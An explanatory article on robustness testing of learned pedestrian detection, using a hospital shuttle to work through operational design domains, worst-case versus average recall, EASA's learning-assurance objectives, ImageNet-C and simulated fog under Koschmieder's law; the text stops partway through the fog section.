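# Robustness testing of learned perception inside and outside the operational domain: what it can and cannot establish

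## What are robustness testing and an operational domain?

Robustness testing means deliberately giving a system bad inputs and observing what it does. The inputs may be degraded, at or beyond the limits of the conditions the designers planned for, or impossible for a working sensor to produce. Software engineers have tested operating systems and code libraries this way since the 1990s, as in the well-known Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University. More recently they have tested learned perception, which is software trained on data to convert readings from cameras, LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) or other sensors into statements about the scene, such as "pedestrian here".

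*Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual method, which is to draw inputs from known boundary, exceptional or invalid cases and then check for failures such as crashes. Checking is harder for perception, because a model that misses a pedestrian does not crash but returns an ordinary-looking output with one detection missing.

A system's operational domain is the written description of the conditions in which it is supposed to work. Many standards call it the operational design domain, or ODD. Without it, a failure is hard to interpret. Missing a pedestrian at midnight is a defect in a detector built for night driving, but it is expected in one offered only for daytime use.

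Suppose a hospital runs a small driverless shuttle around its grounds at low speed. A forward-facing camera feeds a learned pedestrian detector. The maker specifies the shuttle for use in daylight, with visibility of at least 200 m and no more than light rain.

### What the detector takes in and puts out

The detector takes in a single image, which is a grid of pixels, each stored as a few numbers for colour and brightness. It outputs a list of detections, each with a box marking a place in the image, a class label (here "pedestrian"), and a confidence score. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes the same three parts for a detector that finds runways in landing images. Engineers choose a confidence threshold and discard every detection that scores below it.

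To score the detector, people first draw the correct boxes on a set of test images. A detection counts as a true positive if its box overlaps a correct box closely enough. A detection that matches nothing is a false positive, and a real pedestrian without a matching detection is a false negative. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

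If the test images contain 200 pedestrians and the detector finds 190, recall is 95% and the 10 it misses are false negatives. If it also puts 12 boxes around lamp posts and shadows, those are false positives. A false negative may leave the shuttle driving towards a person, while a false positive may make it brake for a lamp post while passengers are standing. Lowering the confidence threshold lets more detections through, which can raise recall but also add false positives, so recall alone is a poor measure of how well the detector works.

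"Closely enough" also needs a number. The common measure is intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes of equal size are offset sideways by a quarter of their width, they share 0.75 of a box and cover 1.25, so their intersection over union is 0.6. That counts as a match under the usual threshold of 0.5 but a miss under the 0.7 that Dario and colleagues chose for runways. At 0.7, their detector had a recall of 0.781 on 2,212 synthetic images. Two recall figures are comparable only if both of these thresholds are known.

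### What "robust" means for a camera

The current vocabulary standard defines robustness as the "degree to which a system or component can function correctly" when it faces "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions" (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2017). This definition comes from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), and *Robustness of software* (Ladkin, 2020) traces it back to at least 1990.

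An invalid camera input is one that no correctly working camera could deliver, such as a frame with half its rows missing, a pixel value outside the allowed range, or the same frame repeated for ten seconds. Conventional software can often catch invalid input by checking its type and range. Ladkin gives the example of a hospital database that accepts body temperatures from 35 to 38 °C and rejects 34 as invalid; 34 would be valid if the programmer had declared the range as 33 to 40. Range checks catch far fewer invalid images, because almost any grid of legal pixel values is a legal image. A frozen frame passes every such check because the only thing wrong with it is that it is old.

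For a camera, stressful environmental conditions are fog, rain, glare, vibration or dirt on the lens. Ladkin argues that the environmental half of the definition hardly applies to software, because air temperature doesn't change the sum of two and three, and that robustness of software therefore means handling invalid inputs. Weather doesn't change the arithmetic inside a trained detector either, but fog changes the pixels, which are the detector's only input, so the environmental half matters a great deal for learned perception that uses a camera.

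The two halves also overlap. NASA's software engineering handbook lists environmental conditions outside the expected range as a cause of invalid data, along with noisy signals and malfunctions. A working camera in dense fog and a camera with something stuck to its lens can produce nearly the same uniformly grey frame.

Ladkin also draws attention to the word "degree". Under this definition, the proper question is strictly how robust a system is, rather than whether it is robust. Other definitions are less specific. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) reports that an existing standard on neural networks defines robustness as maintaining the level of performance under any circumstances, and that computer vision researchers have used the word for anything from accuracy on unseen test images to resistance against deliberate attacks. No camera can literally meet the standard's definition, because "any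 circumstances" includes complete darkness. A usable claim has to specify the disturbance, the acceptable loss of performance, and the conditions in which the claim holds.

### The operational domain as a region

The car industry defines an operational design domain as the operating conditions for which engineers designed a driving system, including restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features (quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, 2026). *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes the domain geometrically. Each relevant parameter has a range of admissible values, and together the ranges define a region in a space with one dimension per parameter. The paper sorts the parameters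 into three groups. Environmental parameters describe the world outside the machine, operational parameters describe what the machine is doing, and system health parameters describe which faults or wear it should tolerate.

With a few plausible figures filled in, the shuttle's domain looks like this:

| Group | Parameter | Admissible values |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Light | Daylight (sun on or above the horizon) |
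| Environmental | Visibility | 200 m or more |
| Environmental | Rain | None to light (0 to 2.5 mm per hour) |
| Operational | Speed | 0 to 20 km/h |
| System health | Camera | No faults, clean lens |

A moment of driving lies inside the domain only if it satisfies all five rows of the table. The true region may be smaller than the table suggests, because some combinations of allowed values may never occur. For example, if the shuttle's controller slows to 10 km/h whenever visibility drops below 300 m, the shuttle never drives at 20 km/h in 200 m visibility, although the table allows each value. Ranges also don't show how often values occur, so Kaakai and colleagues add this where relevant. Under the same table, one shuttle may meet 200 m visibility once a year and another every second morning.

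The table describes the whole shuttle. The shuttle's detector needs its own domain, which engineers derive by refining the system's domain layer by layer down through the design. The terms can be confusing because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the whole system and "ODD" for the learned part, whereas the car industry uses "ODD" for the whole system (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*).

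The learned part's domain may be the same as the system's, larger, or smaller. A larger domain provides a margin. For example, the shuttle's engineers might require the detector to work down to 150 m visibility, so that it still finds people while the shuttle pulls over in thickening fog. A smaller domain usually reflects a lack of data. In the aircraft example of Kaakai and colleagues, a component used during takeoff has to cover altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 ft, but there is too little takeoff data from below sea level to train the model inside it. The model's domain therefore starts at 0 ft, and something other than the model has to handle airfields below sea level.

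Werner and colleagues explain that the learned component's domain also needs finer detail, because developers use it to select training data and to check that the data are complete. "Visibility of 200 m" describes the air, but a person choosing images may need values for brightness, contrast, or the height of a pedestrian in pixels. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a railway inspection task in which experts defined the domain directly by image brightness, rotation of up to 30 degrees either way, and a shift of the part by up to 5 mm.

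### Where an input can lie

Kaakai and colleagues sort the data a learned component may receive into categories based on where the data lie relative to the operational domain. Here is one shuttle input for each category.

| Category | Position | Shuttle input |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside, away from the limits | Noon, drizzle, visibility 2 km, speed 10 km/h |
| Edge case | On the boundary, one parameter at its limit | The same, but with visibility of exactly 200 m |
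| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits together | Visibility of exactly 200 m and rain of exactly 2.5 mm per hour |
| Outlier | Outside | Fog with visibility of 90 m |
| Inlier | Inside only because of a data-handling error | The same fog: a sensor reports 295 feet, and the software reads 295 metres |
| Novelty | Inside as written, but outside if the description had one more parameter | A low sun straight ahead, its reflection on the wet road filling half the frame |

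The paper's definitions of the two boundary categories are not quite consistent. An edge case has "exactly one" parameter at an extreme, but a corner case in the formal list has "at least one", which would make every edge case a corner case too, although the paper also holds that the categories do not overlap. The intended meaning is evidently that a corner case has several parameters at their extremes, since the same list places feasible corner cases at the vertices of the region and a later passage on infeasible ones refers to "two or more" parameters at their extremes.

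Taken literally, the definitions also have the odd result that a shuttle standing still on a dry day is a corner case, because zero is the lower limit for both rain and speed. The limits that matter for testing are presumably those where detection gets harder.

Some corner cases cannot occur, and Kaakai and colleagues class these infeasible cases as outliers. Their example is an aircraft at speed zero and 15,000 ft during takeoff, which is impossible because no runway is that high. The shuttle's equivalent would be 20 km/h at 200 m visibility. Edge cases and feasible corner cases belong to the domain, and the model must behave correctly on them, so a detector that fails at exactly 200 m has failed inside its specification.

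Inliers and novelties are hard to detect because both look nominal. An inlier resembles what Ladkin calls mistaken input, such as a nurse measuring 38 °C and typing 36, and a range check will not find it. Kaakai and colleagues suggest looking for inliers by comparing independent sources, which for the shuttle could mean adding a second visibility sensor. They argue that novelties are harder to detect during operation, because if engineers could recognize such data, they would already have made its distinguishing feature a parameter of the domain, and the data would no longer be novel. Sometimes a novelty is detectable because the output leaves its permitted range. Otherwise, engineers discover it during testing, a review of the domain, or service, and then revise the domain. For example, the shuttle's maker might add the angle between the sun and the camera as a parameter.

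### Outside the domain, or unlike the training data

An operational domain describes weather, roads and traffic in words and numbers. The training data form a distribution of pixels or laser points, which *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) treats as conceptually different from the domain. An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training data, and this can happen inside or outside the domain. Dario and colleagues also say that the operational domain and the training distribution are unrelated in theory.

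| | Like the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the domain** | An adult in ordinary clothes crosses at noon | Somebody crosses at noon in an inflatable dinosaur costume, which no training image shows |
| **Outside the domain** | A pedestrian walks under a street lamp after sunset; the developers trained on a public collection with many night scenes | A pedestrian walks in fog with 50 m visibility; the training set has no fog |

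Cases in the lower left cell are fairly common. When Dario and colleagues compared a public set of 12,212 runway training images with the range of approach paths in their stated domain, only 7,868, about 64%, lay inside it. They removed the rest before training. For the upper right cell, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a rare European traffic sign that appears in only a handful of training images. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. They call both signs "out-of-distribution", the first relative to the model and the second relative to the domain, and much of the confusion in the literature comes from using the term in both senses.

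The two boundaries also differ in how they are defined. A rain gauge can show whether rain exceeds 2.5 mm per hour, but there is no rule for deciding whether an input is "unlike the training data" until somebody picks a measure. Dario and colleagues used four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and set the boundary at the extreme tails of the training images' values. A different measure would put the boundary elsewhere. For these reasons, a check on one boundary cannot replace a check on the other, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) proposes that the system architecture ensure that a learned component receives only inputs that pass both checks.

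Passing both does not guarantee a correct answer. The runway detector made an error in about one in five uncorrupted test images. Dario and colleagues note that a model can fail on data that resembles its training set and succeed on data that doesn't. For example, the shuttle's detector may well find the dinosaur and miss the adult.

Artificially degraded images do not fit neatly into any row of the table. In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues added fog, blur and noise to their runway images but did not change the aircraft's recorded position and attitude. Each image's recorded place relative to the domain therefore stayed the same, and a check on position and attitude could not detect the change, even though the pixels were now further from anything in the training set. Similarly, if a tester adds artificial fog to a noon photograph from the shuttle, the logged visibility is still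 2 km. Whether the result counts as a test inside the domain depends on how much real fog the artificial fog corresponds to.

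## How does robustness testing differ from performance testing?

A performance test checks whether a system meets its stated requirements on data that represent its operational domain. For the shuttle's detector, engineers could record a year of driving around the hospital, draw a random sample of images, mark every pedestrian by hand, and compare the detector's recall with a required value, say 0.95. In a robustness test, the engineers instead choose a difficult condition, such as fog or a wet lens, collect or make images that show it, and check whether the detector still behaves acceptably.

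| | Performance test | Robustness test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the system meet its requirements across normal operation? | Does the system still behave acceptably in this bad condition? |
| Source of inputs | A sample that represents the operational domain | Inputs that testers select, degrade or construct because they expect trouble |
| Pass criterion | A required value over the whole sample | A minimum for each condition, or a limit on the loss compared with clean inputs |
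| What a pass allows one to conclude | Average performance in operation will be close to the measured value, if operation resembles the sample | Behaviour is acceptable under the tested disturbances, at the tested strengths |

A failure also means something different in each kind of test. A recall of 0.93 on the year's sample shows that the detector isn't good enough, but the figure alone doesn't show where the misses occur. A recall of 0.40 in fog identifies a specific weakness. How much that weakness matters depends on how often the hospital has fog, which the test images don't show.

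### An average and a worst case

The difference is easy to write down. Divide the shuttle's operation into *n* conditions. Let *w* be the share of all pedestrians that the shuttle meets in a condition, so that the shares add up to 1, and let *r* be the detector's recall there. Performance is then an average in which each condition counts as much as it occurs:

performance = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

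Robustness is the recall in one condition that the tester has chosen, or the lowest recall in the whole list:

worst case = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

Suppose the detector has the following results. The fog has a visibility of exactly 200 m, so it is still inside the shuttle's domain.

| Condition | Share of pedestrians | Recall | Share × recall | Missed, per 1,000 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.882 | 18 |
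| Light rain | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.072 | 8 |
| Fog at the limit | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 12 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.962 | 38 |

The detector's average of 0.962 meets the requirement of 0.95, although it misses six out of ten pedestrians in fog. Pedestrians in fog make up 2% of all pedestrians but nearly a third of those missed.

The detector would pass even if it found nobody in fog, because its average recall would still be 0.954. With perfect recall in fog, the average would be 0.974. A condition can never move the average by more than its own share, so with these results in clear weather and light rain, the requirement of 0.95 does not constrain recall in fog.

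The average also depends on where the shuttle drives. If the same shuttle moves to a hospital in a river valley, where fog takes up 20% of operation at the expense of clear weather, its average recall falls to about 0.858 and it fails. Nobody has changed the detector, and its recall in fog is 0.40 at both hospitals. With light rain fixed at 8%, it passes only while fog stays below about 4%. For this reason a performance figure describes a detector together with a particular mix of conditions. (The shares also have to count pedestrians and not hours. The example assumes that equally many people are about in all weathers; if fewer people go out in fog, the average is higher still.)

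The worst case, 0.40, doesn't depend on the mix of these three conditions, and no mix can bring the average below it. It does depend on which conditions are listed, so a worst-case figure means little without that list. Adding fog with 90 m visibility may lower the worst case to 0.10, though nobody has promised that the shuttle works in such fog, and adding complete darkness lowers it to zero. Dividing a condition more finely can also lower it. If a tester splits light rain into drizzle and steadier rain, the lower of the two recalls cannot be above the present 0.90.

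For the same reason, testers shouldn't pool the two kinds of data. A representative sample of 2,000 pedestrians contains only 40 in fog, of whom the detector finds 16. That is little evidence for judging recall in fog, so a robustness test might add another 2,000 pedestrians in fog. Pooling the two sets would give a recall of 0.681, which is neither the performance at the hospital nor the recall in fog.

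Suppose a second detector has a recall of 0.80 in every condition and misses the same people whatever the weather. Equal recall alone would not make it stable, because it could miss different people in each condition. This detector is perfectly stable with respect to weather, and in fog it finds twice as many people as the shuttle's detector. But its recall is well below the required 0.95, and overall it misses 200 pedestrians in 1,000, while the shuttle's detector misses 38.

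The steady detector passes a robustness test that allows recall to drop by at most 0.05 from its clear-weather value, but fails one that requires a recall of at least 0.85 in each condition. A detector that never reports anybody would also pass the first test, because its recall is zero in every condition. A limit on the drop in recall therefore makes sense only alongside a performance requirement.

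Real projects set both robustness and performance targets. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024), the report of a research project for EASA, describes a system that transcribes air traffic controllers' speech and has a target word error rate of 10% regardless of noise, accent and speaking rate. For a system that finds damage on aircraft in photographs, the target is 95% accuracy, with no similar clause about conditions. Without the word "regardless", a transcriber could meet the first target while getting four words in ten wrong for speakers with a rare accent, because those speakers would contribute little to the overall error rate.

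Inside the domain, the distinction between robustness testing and performance testing depends partly on how detailed the requirements are. If the shuttle's specification required a recall of at least 0.85 at 200 m visibility, the fog result would be a failure to meet that requirement. Outside the domain, there is normally no such requirement.

### EASA's separate objectives

Aviation guidance separates these questions more carefully than most. EASA's Concept Paper, Issue 02 (2024), lists objectives for companies seeking approval for a product that uses machine learning. Under LM-02, one of the objectives for training and checking the model, the company sets out the expected performance before training starts, along with metrics and acceptable levels for robustness and stability. EASA prescribes no values and notes that the acceptable levels generally depend on the use.

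In the performance test, LM-09, the applicant evaluates the trained model on the test data set, documents the result, and feeds it back into the safety assessment. The shuttle's 0.962 would be a result of this kind. A separate objective, DM-08, has the applicant confirm that the test data cover the whole domain and represent it properly. EASA warns that if developers change the data or the training because of a disappointing test result, they may have spoiled the test set and may need a new, independent one.

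It is harder to determine what LM-09 allows an applicant to infer about operation. Another objective, LM-04, calls for a bound on the gap between the error during development and the error in service. EASA concedes that learning theory's bounds for large neural networks are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of training data. Bounds from a large separate test set avoid that problem. But EASA defines generalisation only for unseen data from the same distribution as the training data, so even a tight bound of either kind gives no information about the error in a kind of weather that the training data lack.

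LM-10 covers requirements-based verification. The applicant writes test cases for each requirement, then analyses whether the cases cover all the requirements. One requirement for the shuttle might be that the detector finds a child standing at the kerb 20 m ahead. A good score on LM-09 doesn't show that the detector meets this requirement, because the random sample may contain three such children or none. LM-10 can miss anything that nobody wrote down as a requirement. If the specification only asks for an overall recall of 0.95, testing against it doesn't require separate tests in fog.

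LM-12 is about the stability of the trained model. (LM-11 sounds similar but concerns the learning algorithm: whether retraining on slightly different data gives much the same model.) EASA defines stability with a formula:

if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here *x* is an input, *x′* is a slightly changed copy, and *f* is the model. If the change to the input is smaller than δ, the change to the output must be smaller than ε. For LM-12, the changes are fluctuations that engineers expect in operation, such as sensor noise, and the applicant must check them throughout the domain, including its edge and corner cases.

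This formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a detector's output can be stable and still wrong. This happens if the shuttle's detector misses a man in fog and misses him again after a tester adds the camera's ordinary noise to the image. The result also depends on which output the tester measures. Suppose noise lowers the confidence score for a pedestrian from 0.52 to 0.49. The change in score is tiny, but with a confidence threshold of 0.50, the pedestrian is dropped from the list of detections. An applicant may therefore report a pass if it measures stability on scores, but a failure if it measures stability on final detections.

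Under LM-13, which covers robustness in adverse conditions, the man in fog counts as a miss. The test cases include edge and corner cases inside the domain, and EASA gives snow and fog as examples for computer vision. The test cases also include singular points, where a mathematical function stops being well-behaved, for instance because it jumps. Adverse conditions can therefore occur inside the domain, so the shuttle's fog at exactly 200 m visibility belongs under LM-13 even though it also makes up 2% of the data for LM-09.

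LM-13 also adds out-of-distribution cases and what EASA calls "adversarial" cases, meaning cases that don't come from the requirements but may affect the expected behaviour. This is broader than the usual meaning, which is an input that an attacker has designed to fool a model. For example, it would include a person carrying a large mirror across the shuttle's path. LM-13 is the only one of these four objectives that calls for a search for problems the requirements don't mention.

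EASA suggests that developers could use optimisation tools to search for such inputs as an attacker would, then add them to the data and retrain. This may well improve the model, but those inputs are no longer a fair test of it. EASA considers formal methods, which prove mathematically how a model behaves over a range of inputs, promising for LM-13, though so far limited to "local evaluations".

The applicant then repeats much of this work on the version of the model that will run on the aircraft's hardware, because converting a model can change its behaviour. The objectives for that version again separate performance (IMP-08), stability (IMP-09) and robustness (IMP-10). The cases suggested for IMP-10 include out-of-distribution inputs but not the adversarial inputs suggested for LM-13. For both versions, EASA also expects the performance evaluation to cover all pairs of domain parameters,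 which makes a weakness in fog, for example, harder to miss than it would be in an overall average.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

None of these objectives is binding. EASA states in the foreword that the Concept Paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". The agency may still refer to it in individual certification projects, so an applicant would be unwise to ignore it. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and to advanced automation, where a human may be remote or absent.

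Binding rules are coming slowly. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) described it as the first part of a two-stage proposal. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that EASA had yet to publish its responses in September. The second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, was also still to come. The direction is fairly clear, though. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) listed robustness testing as part of the evidence for an AI system and suggested that authorities ask whether that evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

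An industry standard is meant to supply the engineering detail. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, is developing it with the engineering association SAE International as ED-324/ARP6983. It was still unpublished at the start of December 2026, and its date has slipped more than once. In August 2025, the slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) changed the target to the third quarter of 2026, after a consultation that drew extensive comments. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026 and a companion document of supporting information due in June 2027. This also matters for the law because NPA 2025-07 refers to the draft standard.

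The EU's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, with its obligations phased in. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no numbers and describes no tests. Article 15 affects certified aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which obliges the EU to take such requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15. The Act deals with type-approved motor vehicles in a similarly indirect way.

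### What official definitions count as robustness

ISO/IEC 24029, the international standard series on the robustness of neural networks, uses the definition with "any circumstances" that no camera can meet. Here it is beside the others:

| Document | What the system has to do | In the face of what |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary (2017) | Function correctly, to some degree | Invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions |
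| ISO/IEC 24029 | Maintain its level of performance | Any circumstances |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Maintain its level of performance | All foreseeable conditions |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Be as resilient as possible | Errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment |

EASA explains foreseeable conditions as the full environment in which the system is assumed to operate, given its intended function, including abnormal and emergency conditions. Night is not foreseeable in this sense for a shuttle that runs only in daylight, even though everybody knows that night will fall. Engineers can apply this definition, but it is hard to reconcile with LM-13, whose out-of-distribution cases may lie outside that environment.

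The definitions differ most in how they treat ordinary data. EASA divides the robustness of a learned component into "generalisation" and "robustness in adverse conditions", and a performance test estimates generalisation. The shuttle's average of 0.962 on unseen images is therefore evidence of robustness in EASA's vocabulary, but under the AI Act it is evidence of accuracy, which Article 15 treats as a separate property. The 2017 vocabulary wouldn't count it as evidence of robustness either, because a sample that is 90% clear weather contains few invalid inputs or stressful conditions.

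The documents also classify deliberate attacks differently. Article 15 puts inputs designed to make a model err under cybersecurity, whereas LM-13 includes a search for them under robustness. EASA gives stability its own objective, while the second part of ISO/IEC 24029 treats it as one of the properties engineers use to assess robustness. LM-13 doesn't name invalid inputs, which make up half of the 2017 definition, so an applicant could work through its list without testing the detector on a frozen frame.

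EASA has known about the mismatch since at least 2023, when its *MLEAP Project* slides listed aligning its definitions with ISO/IEC 24029 as part of the research. A year later, Galibert and colleagues still noted that EASA's view of robustness, which includes edge cases, outliers and adversarial cases, can differ from the ISO/IEC standards' view.

The treatment of internal faults has the largest practical effect. Article 15 counts them under robustness and allows a maker to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. EASA calls the ability to keep operating after an error or a fault "resilience" instead. Suppose the shuttle's maker adds a LiDAR that can stop the vehicle when the camera misses somebody. Under Article 15 the maker can present this as a gain in robustness, even though the camera detector's recall in fog would still be 0.40 in a test along the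 lines of LM-13.

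## How are perturbed inputs made, and how strong should they be?

Testers mostly make perturbed inputs by degrading clear images. The shuttle's engineers could instead photograph people in real fog, but they would have to wait for it, and fewer pedestrians are out in fog, as Mohamed and Huang (2026) point out in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*. Degrading clear images also makes the comparison cleaner. The same person stands in the same place in both versions, so if the detector finds her only in the clear one, the degradation must be the reason.

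| Method | Example | What it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel operation | Add noise, blur or compression | One image | The layout of the scene, such as how far away things are |
| Model of the physics | Compute fog from distance | An image, the distance to every pixel, a few physical constants | Whatever the equation omits, such as patchy fog |
| Rendering in a simulator | Build a street in software and compute the light that reaches the camera | 3D models of the scene, the weather and the camera | Anything nobody modelled |
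| Generative image model | Turn a day photograph into a night one | Many example images of both conditions | A physical measure of strength |
| Search | Try thousands of changes and keep the most damaging | The model under test and a lot of computing time | How likely the change is in operation |

Pixel operations are the easiest to apply. Gaussian noise adds a small random number to each pixel value, blur replaces each value with an average of its neighbours, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. None of these accounts for distance. When a camera moves sideways, a nearby bollard smears across many pixels while a distant building hardly shifts, but ordinary motion blur smears both equally. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) corrects this with a set of 20 corruptions, most of which need the distance to every pixel. Some need a full 3D model of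 the scene, for example to add a lamp that casts correct shadows.

Generative models can produce convincing changes that have no known equation, but the strength of those changes is hard to measure. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) adds fog with an equation that takes a visibility in metres, but makes night scenes with a model that translates day images into night ones and has no setting in lux. Such a model might also repaint a distant pedestrian as a bush, so testers have to check that the original labels still hold.

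### ImageNet-C

The best-known set of pixel operations is ImageNet-C, from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large photo collection for testing whether a model can name the object in a picture.

| Category | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
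| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type has five severity levels, which makes 75 degraded copies of every photograph. The levels are settings in the code and have no physical unit.

For each corruption type, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates at the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. This gives the corruption error:

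CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at severities 1 to 5, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. They divide because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, hides an object more often than a change in brightness does. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the plain average over all types, usually written as a percentage:

mCE = (CE₁ + CE₂ + … + CE₁₅) / 15

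The score is defined so that AlexNet gets 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a newer and deeper network, scored 76.7 overall, with a corruption error of 66 for fog and 89 for frosted-glass blur.

ResNet-50 also makes fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%), so its lower corruption error is not clear evidence of greater robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative corruption error, which first subtracts each model's clean error from its error at each level. Suppose an old model gets 40% of clean images and 70% of foggy ones wrong, and a new model gets 20% and 50% wrong. The new model's corruption error is 50/70, or 71%. Its relative corruption error is 30/30, or 100%, because fog raises both models' error rates by 30 percentage points. By this measure, they found negligible change between AlexNet and the ResNet family.

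The mCE also gives fog a weight of one fifteenth, whether the camera works in a river valley or in a warehouse. Summing the error rates over the five severity levels hides the level at which a model breaks down, since rates of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 90% give the same total as 26% at every level.

The benchmark is also dated. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that most of its corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on photographs from the web, because many of those photographs are already blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. A high score may therefore only reflect training on the same distortions. Their replacement uses six deliberately artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture out of small unrelated pictures. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers on it. This is a better test of how a model handles unfamiliar input,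 but it is of little use to the shuttle's engineers, who need to know whether the detector works in fog and would want it to have been trained on fog.

ImageNet-C's fog is of limited use because it ignores distance. It comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which draws random cloud-like textures; an adapted copy of the code in the software package YAMLE generates a random height map. The texture doesn't depend on what the photograph shows, so it can hide a bench 5 m away as much as a tower 500 m away.

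### Simulated fog, step by step

Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and a short equation describes this effect. Fog removes some of the light travelling from the scene to the camera and scatters daylight into the lens.

Each thin layer of fog removes a small fixed fraction of the light that passes through it. If that fraction is β per metre, the share of light that survives a distance of *d* metres is

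t = exp(−βd)

For the added light, imagine looking into endless fog, with nothing in it. Its brightness is *A*, the airlight. Now divide the line of sight at distance *d*. The fog beyond that point also has brightness *A*, but only the share *t* of its light reaches the camera, so it contributes *At*. The fog in front must contribute the rest, which is *A*(1 − *t*). If an object stands at distance *d*, it replaces the fog behind it, and the pixel's brightness becomes

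image = scene × t + airlight × (1 − t)

This is Koschmieder's law. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands 50 m away in front of a pale wall. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the coat has a brightness of 0.10, the wall 0.60 and the airlight 0.80. With *t* = 0.376, the coat appears at 0.537 and the wall at 0.725. Both look lighter, and the difference between them shrinks from 0.50 to 0.188, 37.6% of its original value. The airlight adds the same amount to both, so it doesn't affect the difference, and *t* is also the share of contrast that remains.

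Visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to a chosen threshold, traditionally 2%. Setting exp(−βV) = 0.02 gives

β = −ln(0.02) / V = 3.912 / V

At the shuttle's limit of 200 m, β is 0.0196 per metre. A person 50 m away keeps exp(−0.978), or about 38%, of their contrast.

Many papers use a threshold of 5% instead, which changes the constant to 2.996. They include Mohamed and Huang's paper and *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), an influential earlier work on simulated fog. At 200 m visibility, the same person then keeps 47%. Fog with a visibility of 200 m under the 2% convention has a visibility of 153 m under the 5% convention. Unless the shuttle's specification states the convention, the maker can count a morning as inside the domain while the hospital counts it as outside. The conversion from visibility to β is also easy to get wrong. *Simulating Refractive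 Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) sets visibility to 100 m at the 5% threshold, which gives a β of 0.030, but the paper prints 0.0375, which corresponds to 80 m.

The equation requires the distance *d* for every pixel. In fog with 200 m visibility, a person keeps 82% of their contrast at 10 m and 14% at 100 m, so the same contrast reduction can't be applied to the whole image. Ordinary photographs don't record distance, and *FogGuard* (2024) notes that none of the three detection datasets it considers provides it. The crude solution is to invent the distances. *Simulating Refractive Distortions* assumes that distance falls evenly from 160 m at the top of the image to zero at the bottom. If a nearby pedestrian's head is 40% of the way down the image and her feet are 80% of the way down, her head is treated as 96 m away and her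 feet as 32 m away. With a β of 0.030, her head keeps 6% of its contrast and her feet keep 38%.

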